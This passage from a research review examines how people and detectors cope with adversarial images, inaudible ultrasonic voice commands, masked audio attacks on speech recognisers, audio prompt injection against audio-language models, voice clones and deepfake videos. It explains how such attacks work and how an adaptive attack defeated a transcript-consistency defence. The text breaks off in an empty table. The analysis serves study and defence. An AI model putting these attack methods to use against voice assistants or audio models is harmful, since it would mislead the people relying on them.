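In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people on photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each person looked at a cross until a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, then appeared for 20 milliseconds each, and the person pressed one of two buttons to say which class the photograph showed. People make some mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, which makes it possible to measure small influences on their choices. The short exposure also leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections to act, and the networks in the study had no such connections.

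Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on alterations transferring from networks to people. They designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once. In front of the networks they put a simulated retina, which blurred the outer parts of the picture more than the centre, as the eye does, so that the alteration could not depend on detail too fine for a person to see. The perturbation size was 32, an eighth of the full range, which is large enough to notice on a screen. Two networks not used in the design made the intended mistake on 57 to 89% of images, depending on the class and the condition.

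Any noise can make a photograph harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped alteration is just as strong and has the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the object, and it changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People were also more accurate with the flipped version. Some people were tested on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 sets of results, and accuracy was lower with the aligned alteration in 61 of them. The evidence was strong for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

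In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". The perturbation size was slightly larger, at 40. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other. In all three pairs, people chose the class that the image had been altered towards more than half the time. The effect was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

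The alterations therefore pushed people's choices in a particular direction, but this doesn't show that anyone saw a dog, because there was no button for "neither". There was little evidence on longer viewing. Thirteen people answered an email survey after the experiment, and the paper reports the result for only one picture, a spider that people had often taken for a snake when it was shown briefly.

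### The same photographs without a time limit

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer series of experiments by a group that included several of the same researchers. Its first experiment, with 38 participants, is the 2018 experiment reported again, so the two papers provide only one test of brief glimpses. In the later analysis, errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control.

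In another experiment, 50 people sorted cats from dogs online with no time limit. Their error rate was 13.5% with the aligned alteration and 8.9% with the control, so the difference remained. But a perturbation size of 32 may simply hide the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped control hides something less important. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the effect in the timed experiment too.

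The experimenters then tried smaller perturbation sizes, from 2 to 16. People who classified one altered image at a time made relatively few mistakes, even at 16. The experimenters needed a more sensitive question to detect any influence, so they put two copies of the same photograph side by side, left them on screen until the person chose, and asked which looked more like a particular thing.

They did this in three ways:

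- With 389 participants, both copies showed, for example, a cat. One alteration made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. People might just have picked the sharper copy.
- With 396 participants, the photograph showed something else. One copy had an alteration towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that alteration. People might have picked the more distorted copy, though a separate test found that distortion did not explain their choices.
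- With 389 participants, one copy had an alteration towards "cat" and the other an alteration towards "truck". The experimenters sometimes asked for the more cat-like copy and sometimes for the more truck-like one. Distortion can't explain a choice that changes with the question, although it is an odd question to ask about two photographs of an omelette.

In all three experiments, people favoured the copy that the networks' answers predicted, by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. At the smallest perturbation size, 2, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been part of the design.

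With 389 people making 96 choices each, a preference two percentage points above 50% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The result would be the same if the alteration determined 4% of the choices and people chose at random for the rest. The equivalent share for the network is 71%.

### Why "more cat-like" doesn't mean "a cat"

Suppose someone has to decide which of two copies of a photograph of a truck looks more like a cat. The wheels, cab and outline are the same in both, so they don't help, and a very faint cat-like trace in one copy can tip the choice. If the same person has to name the object in that copy, the trace competes with the wheels and cab, and the person answers "truck".

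In a simple model, each judgement compares two amounts of evidence, and the difference between them varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. Shifting the average difference by 0.05 standard deviations turns an even choice into a 52% preference. If the person would otherwise mistake the truck for a cat 1% of the time, the same shift raises that figure to about 1.1%. The paired comparison can therefore detect influences that would almost never change what a person calls an object.

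The experiments do support the claim that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues also compared alterations from two types of network. One type's alterations followed the edges of objects, and people responded more to those. People and networks both use edges, so altering an edge could plausibly affect both. But a driver or a guard has to name what is there, and small alterations caused few errors on that task.

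### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could predict a machine's mistakes, using eight online experiments with 1,800 participants. Many of the images were artificial patterns that a network confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled "bagel". The researchers told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess what those were. When choosing between the machine's label and a random one, participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants scored above chance, and 90% did so when simply asked "What is this?"

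Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to counting participants in this way. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so someone who matched the machine twice and disagreed 46 times counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched exactly once. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person gave the machine's label.

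| Images and choices in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random label | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static: pick one of eight | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine choices | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch: two labels | 73% | 50% |
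| Computer models of altered objects: two labels | 60% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which wrong answers they were offered. One pattern contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". Next to randomly chosen labels, "volcano" is an easy guess. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Over ten such patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 of its classes, so people could make little use of whatever it relied on to single out "volcano".

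They also made new images resembling television static, and people matched these to the machine's labels no better than chance. Their last experiment used images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. If people shared the weakness that let these images fool many networks, they should have agreed with the machine's labels more often, but with competing labels their agreement was slightly below chance. An alteration's success against many networks is therefore poor evidence that it will also fool a person.

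The two papers disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data itself. Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and they doubt that people could guess the label for very faint noise. People can often see some resemblance once they have a short list of labels. That might help an investigator who already suspects that a sign has been tampered with, but it doesn't show that someone watching a camera feed would suspect anything or make the same mistake as the machine.

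### Larger alterations that change what people report

Alterations designed with a different kind of network have affected people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained on adversarial examples, which makes them harder to fool with small changes. They showed the altered images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and asked which of nine kinds of animal each one showed. At the main size limit they set for alterations, about 90% of answers did not name the animal in the original photograph. When the alteration aimed at a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect.

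They limited each alteration to a total distance of 30 over all the pixel values, while two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, the largest alteration allowed would change each value by about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255, but some areas can change much more because the limit is on the total. That average is ten times the smallest perturbation size that Veerabadran and colleagues used, but less than the 32 allowed in the 2018 experiment, where the effect was far weaker. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that the type of network used to design an alteration matters as much as its size.

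It is less clear that people were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. But their alterations could add recognisable features, and some images combined features of two animals. If an alteration adds parts of a bird to a photograph of a dog, someone who reports a bird may be describing the picture accurately. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen that once an alteration fools people who have no time limit, researchers need something better than human labels to decide what the image shows. Either way, if an attacker can alter a security camera's stored images this much, a person who reviews them can be misled along with the machine.

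Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether networks trained to resist attacks see much as people do. They took four such networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed, with one classifying a picture as a lion, for example, and the other as a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit, with ten people judging each picture. Each network predicted individual choices with 48.6 to 51.3% accuracy, whereas the majority answer of the other viewers predicted them with 85.0 to 86.8% accuracy.

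The average had to be near 50% because the two networks gave opposite answers to every picture, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other. The experiment also found that none of the four networks did clearly better than the rest, and that people largely agreed with each other about pictures that the networks disagreed on. A fairer comparison uses 17 other attack-resistant networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. On difficult images, a person can therefore add something to a robust network's answer, although a second person would disagree with the first almost one time in five.

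*Perceptual boundary* experiments study those disagreements between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images near the border between two of a network's categories, such as a bird and a monkey. Adjusting a network to a group's answers improved its predictions by about 4%, and adjusting it to one person's answers improved them by about 2%. The experimenters then chose images intended to steer individual participants. If attackers could do this reliably, an average over many viewers would understate the risk to a particular viewer, but gains this small don't suggest that they can yet.

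When a person and a machine disagree about an image, the machine may be right. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs until they turned into coloured noise, but the target network still labelled them correctly with almost complete confidence. A second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only about 49% of the small photographs at the largest alteration. Five people also did worse than the target network, though five is too few to measure how often viewers fail. Someone reviewing such an image could not confirm the label even though it was right.

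### What a longer look repairs

The 63-millisecond experiments are weak evidence about how an attentive driver sees a sign. At 25 mph, a car travels about 70 cm in that time, and a driver who can first read a sign from 40 m away has about three and a half seconds before reaching it. The driver can use those seconds to look again and take in the surroundings. People made few errors in the untimed naming task, which suggests that this is enough time to overcome most small alterations.

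Extra time helps less when the second look gives the same misleading evidence as the first. Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and the effect of their alterations hardly changed. Similarly, a disguised boat looks the same however long a lookout watches it from the same distance. We can't tell from the experiments on altered images whether people would notice the boat behaving oddly, because those experiments all used still pictures.

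What people notice by watching longer also depends on attention. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes in a video of a ball game. A person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game for about five seconds, and 46% of the 192 viewers did not notice. Experts also miss things this way. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty missed it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

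The simulated CCTV watch that Reifschneider cites is closer to a guard's work. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (2014), by Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, compared 84 infantry personnel who had experience of such monitoring with 87 civilians. In questionnaires after the watch, 66% of participants failed to report a conspicuous event in the area they were attending to. When the event was relevant to their task, 55% did not report it, compared with 79% when it was irrelevant. Experience with monitoring did not make participants less likely to miss the event. Participants' descriptions during the watch showed a similar pattern, so they are unlikely to have noticed the event and then forgotten it.

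The participants failed to notice the event at all, whereas people fooled by a disguise see something but mistake it for something harmless. Watching for longer would not necessarily help, because the event was visible and the participants were already looking in the right place. A second watcher might help. If two people each missed the event 66% of the time, independently of each other, both would miss it 44% of the time. But two guards with the same instructions will probably attend to the same things, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. A second watcher could be more useful if given a different task, such as checking only for unexpected movement.

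Slow changes are also hard to see because they don't produce the flicker or movement that draws attention to a sudden change. *Change blindness* is the failure to notice a difference between an earlier and a later view, and most experiments produce it by interrupting the view with a blank screen or a cut. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption*, removed the interruption and altered photographs gradually over 12 seconds. People who were looking for a change still often missed it.

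Watching a slowly changing scene for longer gives the change more time to grow, as with the slow drift that passes a tracker's gate. But this helps a person only if they can compare the scene with a reliable record of how it looked at the start. A camera system that keeps the original image can make that comparison pixel by pixel.

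## Experiments on sound: hidden commands, altered speech and cloned voices

Unlike a sign, which a viewer can look at again, a sound is gone once it stops, and few people have a recording to check. People can't hear an ultrasonic command, but a phone may act on it. Altered speech sounds like an ordinary sentence or song, but the speech recogniser transcribes different words. A cloned voice sounds like a particular person, and it may also fool a system that identifies callers by voice.

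### Commands that nobody hears

Microphones in phones and smart speakers should pick up only audible sound, which ends at about 20 kHz. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) showed that they also respond to ultrasound. The output of an ideal microphone is proportional to the sound *s* that reaches it, but a real one adds a small term that depends on the square of the sound:

output = *As* + *Bs*².

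Squaring a mixture of two tones creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, because cos *a* × cos *b* = ½ cos(*a* − *b*) + ½ cos(*a* + *b*). If a loudspeaker plays tones at 25 and 27 kHz, the microphone's output will contain a 2 kHz tone that nobody in the room could hear. Speech is a mixture of many tones, and ultrasound can carry all of them into the microphone this way. The device filters out frequencies above 20 kHz, but the filter comes after the microphone, so it removes the ultrasound and leaves the command.

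Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognition systems on 16 models of phone, tablet, watch, computer, smart speaker and car. Silent commands started a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 cm away and an iPhone 6s from only 4 cm, while an iPhone 6 Plus responded to its wake phrase but recognised no command. In nine of the 17 successful recognition tests, the greatest working distance was 30 cm or less. Song and Mittal, in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reported ranges of more than three metres for an Android phone and more than two metres for an Amazon Echo. Both studies are nine years old, so phones now on sale may respond differently.

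People can't hear the signal, however carefully they listen. The owner might still notice the device answering, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a command can also dim the screen or turn down the volume.

### Speech that sounds unchanged

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides each second of a recording into 50 frames. It gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. It then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so the frames *a*, *a*, *b*, blank, blank, *b* become "abb". Each second of sound consists of 16,000 numbers, and an attacker with full access to the network can calculate how changing each number would affect the letters. As with pixels in an image, many tiny changes can together produce a different transcript.

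Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 short recordings and made a speech recogniser transcribe the exact phrase every time. The added sound peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording's own peak, or at about 2.8% of its amplitude, with 95% of cases between 0.6% and 18%. They also made the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech and, in a hiding attack, speech as silence. They fed all the recordings to the recogniser as files, without playing them through a loudspeaker.

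They described the changes as nearly inaudible, and as well as measuring the size of the changes, they invited readers to listen for themselves. In a later listening test by other researchers, people said that 66% of examples made this way contained noise, compared with 19% of unaltered recordings.

Later attacks hid the changes better by using *frequency masking*, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard sound that listeners won't hear. An attacker can calculate how loud a change can be at each moment and frequency before the original recording stops masking it, and try to keep the changes below that limit.

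Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used this method on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. In one example, Kaldi transcribed an altered recording of a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you." Twenty-two people then typed what they heard through headphones in a soundproof room. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones. Nobody could make out the hidden phrase. In a separate test, listeners who could compare the two versions directly usually rated the original higher for quality.

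Masking made the attack less reliable. With no limit on audible noise, Kaldi got 1.4% of the attacker's intended words wrong. A limit based on human hearing raised the error rate to 64%, and better timing of the hidden words lowered it to 36%.

Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking and still got Lingvo, another recogniser, to transcribe each of their 1,000 altered recordings as the intended sentence. They recruited 80 people online, gave each one of three listening tasks, and let them replay the recordings.

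| Listeners' answers | Unaltered | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked | Masked and adapted to room echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% | 83% |
| Chose the original as more natural | – | 82% | 66% | 89% |
| Judged the two recordings identical | 85% | 24% | 76% | 29% |

The test in the first row is most like an attack, because a victim hears only one version. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When people could compare the versions, they chose the original 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. As with the paired photographs, comparing versions directly reveals differences that people would probably miss otherwise.

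The last column shows the results for recordings that Qin and colleagues prepared for use in a room. Echo changes the sound before it reaches a microphone, and the masked recordings never worked in simulated rooms. Versions adapted to echo worked about half the time, but people heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of unaltered recordings in that round of tests. Even these versions did not work reliably outside the simulation. *Imperio* (2019) then reported successful attacks through the air in various real rooms, including rooms the attacker had not measured and positions where the loudspeaker had no direct line to the microphone. Its method could also apply the hearing limits, which the paper describes as making the changes less perceptible, a weaker claim than that people can't hear them.

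In all these tests, people understood the original words, so a human transcript would expose the attack. But people rarely transcribe a song playing near a phone. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) tested the opposite case by overlaying speech with a sound derived from the speaker's own voice. Five recognisers failed to transcribe the result, while people could still pick out the words.

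### Newer models that answer questions about sound

An audio-language model joins a large language model to an *encoder*, a network that turns sound into numbers the language model can use. The combined model can transcribe speech and answer questions about music and background noise, so an attacker can try to cause wrong answers as well as wrong transcripts.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes a single alteration that works across different recordings and speakers. The researchers tested it on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, and report consistently high success in steering its answers. The method does not need access to the language model. If several products use the same public encoder, an attacker could study that encoder without seeing the rest of any product.

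*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes the alteration to resemble natural room echo, which people are used to hearing. It assesses how noticeable the change is with two calculated measures, one of them the signal-to-noise ratio. Schönherr and colleagues had warned that this ratio doesn't reflect what people perceive, so a good score is weaker evidence than a listening test.

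Ordinary speech with no hidden signal can also, in effect, serve as an appearing attack on these models. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a recording might contain a woman asking whether anyone had just heard a car horn, although no horn sounds. If asked when the horn occurs, a model may give a start and end time.

The experimenters planted the false suggestion either in the written question or in the recording, and the models accepted it far more often in the recording. When asked directly about sounds that would plausibly fit the scene, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 15.6% of the false suggestions in text and 67.1% of those in sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the figures were 28.3% and 94.6%. Questions that assumed the sound was present fooled the models more often than direct questions did. A person would presumably notice the difference between hearing a horn and hearing someone mention one,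 so a human listener could correct the model without special equipment.

### Comparing the first half with the whole

One possible defence is to clean up the recording before transcribing it. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried rounding the sound values, smoothing them and reducing the number of samples per second. These steps disrupted ordinary attacks, but attackers who knew which step would be used succeeded with 90 to 100% of recordings. The researchers then proposed a temporal consistency check designed for speech.

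The check has four steps:

1. Transcribe the first part of the recording alone, usually the first half.
2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Take the same number of words from the start of the full transcript as the first part produced.
4. Count the differences, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose someone says "please turn the lights off when you leave the room". The first half of the recording, transcribed alone, might come out as "please turn the light" because the cut falls in the middle of a word. The full transcript starts "please turn the lights", so one word in four differs. Now suppose an attacker has altered the recording so that the full transcript is "open the front door and switch off the alarm". The first half alone might come out as "oh then fronds", which differs from "open the front" in all three words. A threshold of 50% differing words would pass the unaltered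 recording and flag the altered one.

The altered recording fails because the attacker adjusted the sound as a whole. DeepSpeech uses later sounds to help interpret earlier ones, so removing the second half can stop the alteration from working in the first. In unaltered speech, later sounds usually make little difference to how the system interprets the opening words.

Yang and colleagues measured the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered recording shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. Their check scored 0.936 on Common Voice, a public collection of short recordings, and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook extracts. It also detected every sample they had of a published attack that hides commands in songs.

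A device that listens all day needs a low false-alarm rate, and at such a rate a check with an AUC of 0.936 could miss many attacks. If the disagreement scores of unaltered and altered recordings followed bell curves of equal width, the check would catch about 69% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 43% at a rate of 1%. The real scores may be distributed differently. Yang and colleagues left out one-second, one-word commands, which have too little structure over time for the check to use.

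*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which presents a different attack on speech recognisers, calls the check simple and highly effective against traditional attacks.

### When the attacker prepares for the cut

Yang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the check. Changing only the first half of the recording succeeded 2% of the time. Altering the halves separately and joining them failed, because the joined recording no longer produced the intended phrase. A third method altered the recording so that both the first half and the whole produced the intended words. When the check cut the recording at the point the attacker had prepared for, the AUC fell close to the 0.5 expected from guessing: 0.607 when the check compared words and 0.518 when it compared letters.

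They responded by cutting at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. Against an attacker who had prepared for three possible cuts, this gave an AUC of 0.785 when comparing words and 0.832 when comparing letters. They concluded that the random version was robust.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the attacks in these tests sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise. An attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original speech, so the failures suggested a fault in the attacks rather than strength in the defence.

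They built a new attack that made the whole recording produce the chosen phrase and made its first quarter, half and three-quarters produce the matching opening words. They hoped this would also work for cuts at other points, and all their recordings produced the chosen phrase and passed the randomised check. The typical size of the largest change rose from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 steps, so the check forced the attacker to make the alteration about one decibel louder. *WaveGuard* (2021), a later study of audio defences, accepts that this attack made the check ineffective.

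The extra comparison made the attack only slightly harder because both transcripts came from the same recogniser and from overlapping parts of the same recording. Each new cut adds a condition the attacker must meet, but a four-second recording has 64,000 numbers to adjust. Tramèr and colleagues did not play their recordings through the air, where echo makes precise alterations less reliable, so the check might be harder to evade there.

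The check would not help with the other two deceptions either. Once a microphone has recovered an ultrasonic command, the command is ordinary speech, so the transcript of its first half should agree with the transcript of the whole. The same is true of a sentence in a cloned voice. The deception is about where the sound came from or who spoke, and comparing transcripts cannot test either.

### Voices that listeners recognise

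A cloning system reduces a sample of someone's speech to a numerical description of the voice, then applies that description to new text or to another person's speech (*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, 2025). By 2023, a sample of a few seconds to a few minutes was enough, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*. That paper also cites reports that clones could get past banks' voice identification.

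In most listening tests, people decide whether a recording is genuine. Mai and colleagues (2023) played genuine and synthetic speech to 529 speakers of English or Mandarin, who answered correctly on 73% of trials. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which reviews this work, cites another study with more than 1,200 participants that also found 73% accuracy. It also cites a pooled analysis that estimated accuracy for audio at 62%, but that estimate is based on only eight results and is very uncertain.

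In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington and colleagues (2024) cloned the voices of more than 200 speakers and asked listeners whether the clone and the real recording came from the same person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* reports that listeners said yes on about 80% of trials, and that they identified a recording as artificial only about 60% of the time. A fraudster needs the victim to mistake the clone for the real person, because someone who believes a relative is calling may never ask whether the voice is synthetic.

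A much larger test gives a more recent picture. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about speech that included the output of 138 synthesis systems. The paper compares its results with those of a study of 472 people from 2021:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine speech correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

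The paper attributes the change in the second row to growing suspicion of recordings. But suspicion alone would have led people to catch more fakes as well as reject more genuine speech. They caught slightly fewer fakes, so the fakes have probably become harder to tell from real speech. The two studies also used different participants and recordings, which could account for some of the change.

The 2026 listeners detected 71.2% of the fake speech and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the genuine speech. If one call in a hundred were fake, listeners with the same rates would flag about 71 of the 100 fakes among 10,000 calls, along with about 3,554 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Only about 2% of the flagged calls would be fake. The participants also knew they were judging whether speech was genuine, and someone answering the phone usually isn't listening for that.

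Smaller experiments suggest that people may notice differences between real and synthetic speech even when they fail to identify the synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. They detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, but they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as clarity and expressiveness. Fully synthetic speech may have been especially hard to detect because the recording contains no genuine section for comparison.

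### What makes listeners better

Practice helps somewhat. Participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* became more accurate over successive rounds, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which training sessions improved detection. It also reports an advantage for people listening to their native language. Technical knowledge seems to matter less. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large study in which people with experience in information technology did no better than others. Older participants in that study were easier to fool than younger ones.

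Replaying a clip or spending longer on the decision made little difference. This fits the earlier point about correlated errors, since a second hearing presents the same evidence. Longer clips might still help, because they add new sounds, which might include an odd pause or pronunciation that a short clip lacks.

A friend of the speaker might notice an unusual phrase, but might also accept a familiar-sounding voice without looking for faults. The averages above don't separate friends from strangers, so they can't be used to distinguish these effects.

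### Detectors, prompts and extra microphones

Software can look for traces of synthesis that people don't hear. Researchers often compare such detectors on shared collections of genuine and fake speech from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* notes that detectors are highly accurate on familiar attacks but often fail on speech from synthesis systems that were not in their training data. New systems appear all the time, so a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar ones matters most.

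The study of human listeners and detectors in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* found that the two tend to fail on similar types of attack. Adding a listener to check a detector's results would therefore catch fewer of the detector's misses than the listener's overall accuracy suggests.

A replayed recording contains the real person's voice, so a detector trained only on signs of synthesis may miss it. To catch the replay, the detector would have to recognise traces of the loudspeaker or of the room where the attacker made the recording.

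A fixed password is a poor defence against either method. Zhang and colleagues trained an iPhone 4S to respond to "Hey Siri" in one synthetic voice, and 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also activated it. The researchers could also activate it by joining pieces of other words in the trained voice. The results and the phone are old, but they show that matching a short phrase can be a weak test of identity.

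An unpredictable phrase protects better against recordings. If a bank asks the caller to repeat six random digits, an old recording of six digits has one chance in a million of matching. This is a form of challenge-response, and it has the weakness described earlier, because it shows that the reply is new but doesn't show that the right person gave it. A cloning system can speak the digits as soon as someone types them. With a system that converts one person's voice into another's, the impostor can hear the request and answer it directly. Only the processing delay might reveal the impostor, and the bank would have to distinguish it from a slow connection or a hesitant customer.

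Extra microphones make ultrasonic commands easier to catch, because ultrasound weakens faster with distance than audible sound does. A device with several microphones can compare how loud the command is at each one and check whether the pattern fits audible speech. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes one such system, EarArray, which detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with almost 98% accuracy. A second transcript from the same microphone would not provide this loudness comparison. The extra microphones do not help in this way against an altered song or a cloned voice played through an ordinary loudspeaker, because both reach the device as audible sound.

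## Synthetic faces and video: tests on viewers and detectors

A synthetic video has to look right in every frame and move plausibly from one frame to the next, which should give a viewer more chances to notice a fault than a cloned voice gives a listener. The two main kinds are face swaps and fully generated clips. In a *face swap*, software puts a new face on a person in genuine footage, and the new face copies the movements of that person, whom researchers call the *driver*. In a fully generated clip, a model creates the whole scene, often from a written description. *Deepfake* usually means a convincing fake of a person, though some researchers use the word for any synthetic media. Because the motion in a face swap comes from a real person and the motion in a generated clip comes from a model, a check on movement may catch one and miss the other.

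### How well viewers do

Much of the research on viewers is older than the current generators. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. Average accuracy was 57% for video and 53% for images, where guessing would score 50%. The margin of error for video ran from 48 to 67%, so the video result is compatible with guessing. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a later test on online crowds, cites the same analysis as finding that people have more trouble identifying manipulated videos than authentic ones, and that brief training or feedback helps only modestly.

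*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) reports the largest of the older experiments, with 15,016 participants. Groh and colleagues found that people were about as accurate as the leading detection model of the time but made different mistakes. Participants who could see the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone. When the prediction was wrong, though, they often adopted the model's mistake and became less accurate.

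Newer tests use whole scenes from recent generators. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025 with silent clips about seven seconds long. Half came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and half were genuine footage of similar scenes, such as someone preparing avocado toast. Each person judged 18 clips and got 62.5% right on average, where guessing would score 50%. That score depends partly on how the researchers chose the clips. They rewrote their prompts when the generated clips kept showing implausible movement, and used a pilot test to remove clips of unsuitable difficulty. An attacker can also discard bad attempts, so the selection is realistic, but the score doesn't show how well people judge typical generated clips.

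People were poor at predicting their own accuracy. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right after predicting 59%, and the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right after predicting 64%. Each person judged only 18 clips, so luck alone would produce about two-thirds of the observed variation in scores even if everyone were equally able. Some of the lowest scorers were therefore probably unlucky rather than overconfident. Overconfident people were also more willing to share the clips they took for genuine.

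Average accuracy can hide large differences between generation methods. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, which they could replay. Overall accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Viewers spotted 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. Each of these figures is based on six clips, and each method used a different model, so the difference may be due to the model rather than the method. Viewers recognised genuine clips of natural scenery as real only about 48% of the time.

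*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, with three reviewers for each of 17,850 videos. Reviewers could compare 16 frames from each clip side by side. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as not correct, so 50% is not the right baseline.

### Whether movement helps

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested both stills and video. In one study, 2,203 students each rated 200 photographs of faces, half of them synthetic. In the other, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips of people talking, again half synthetic. About half of these students heard the sound, and the rest watched muted clips.

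| Test | Genuine items judged correctly | Synthetic items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
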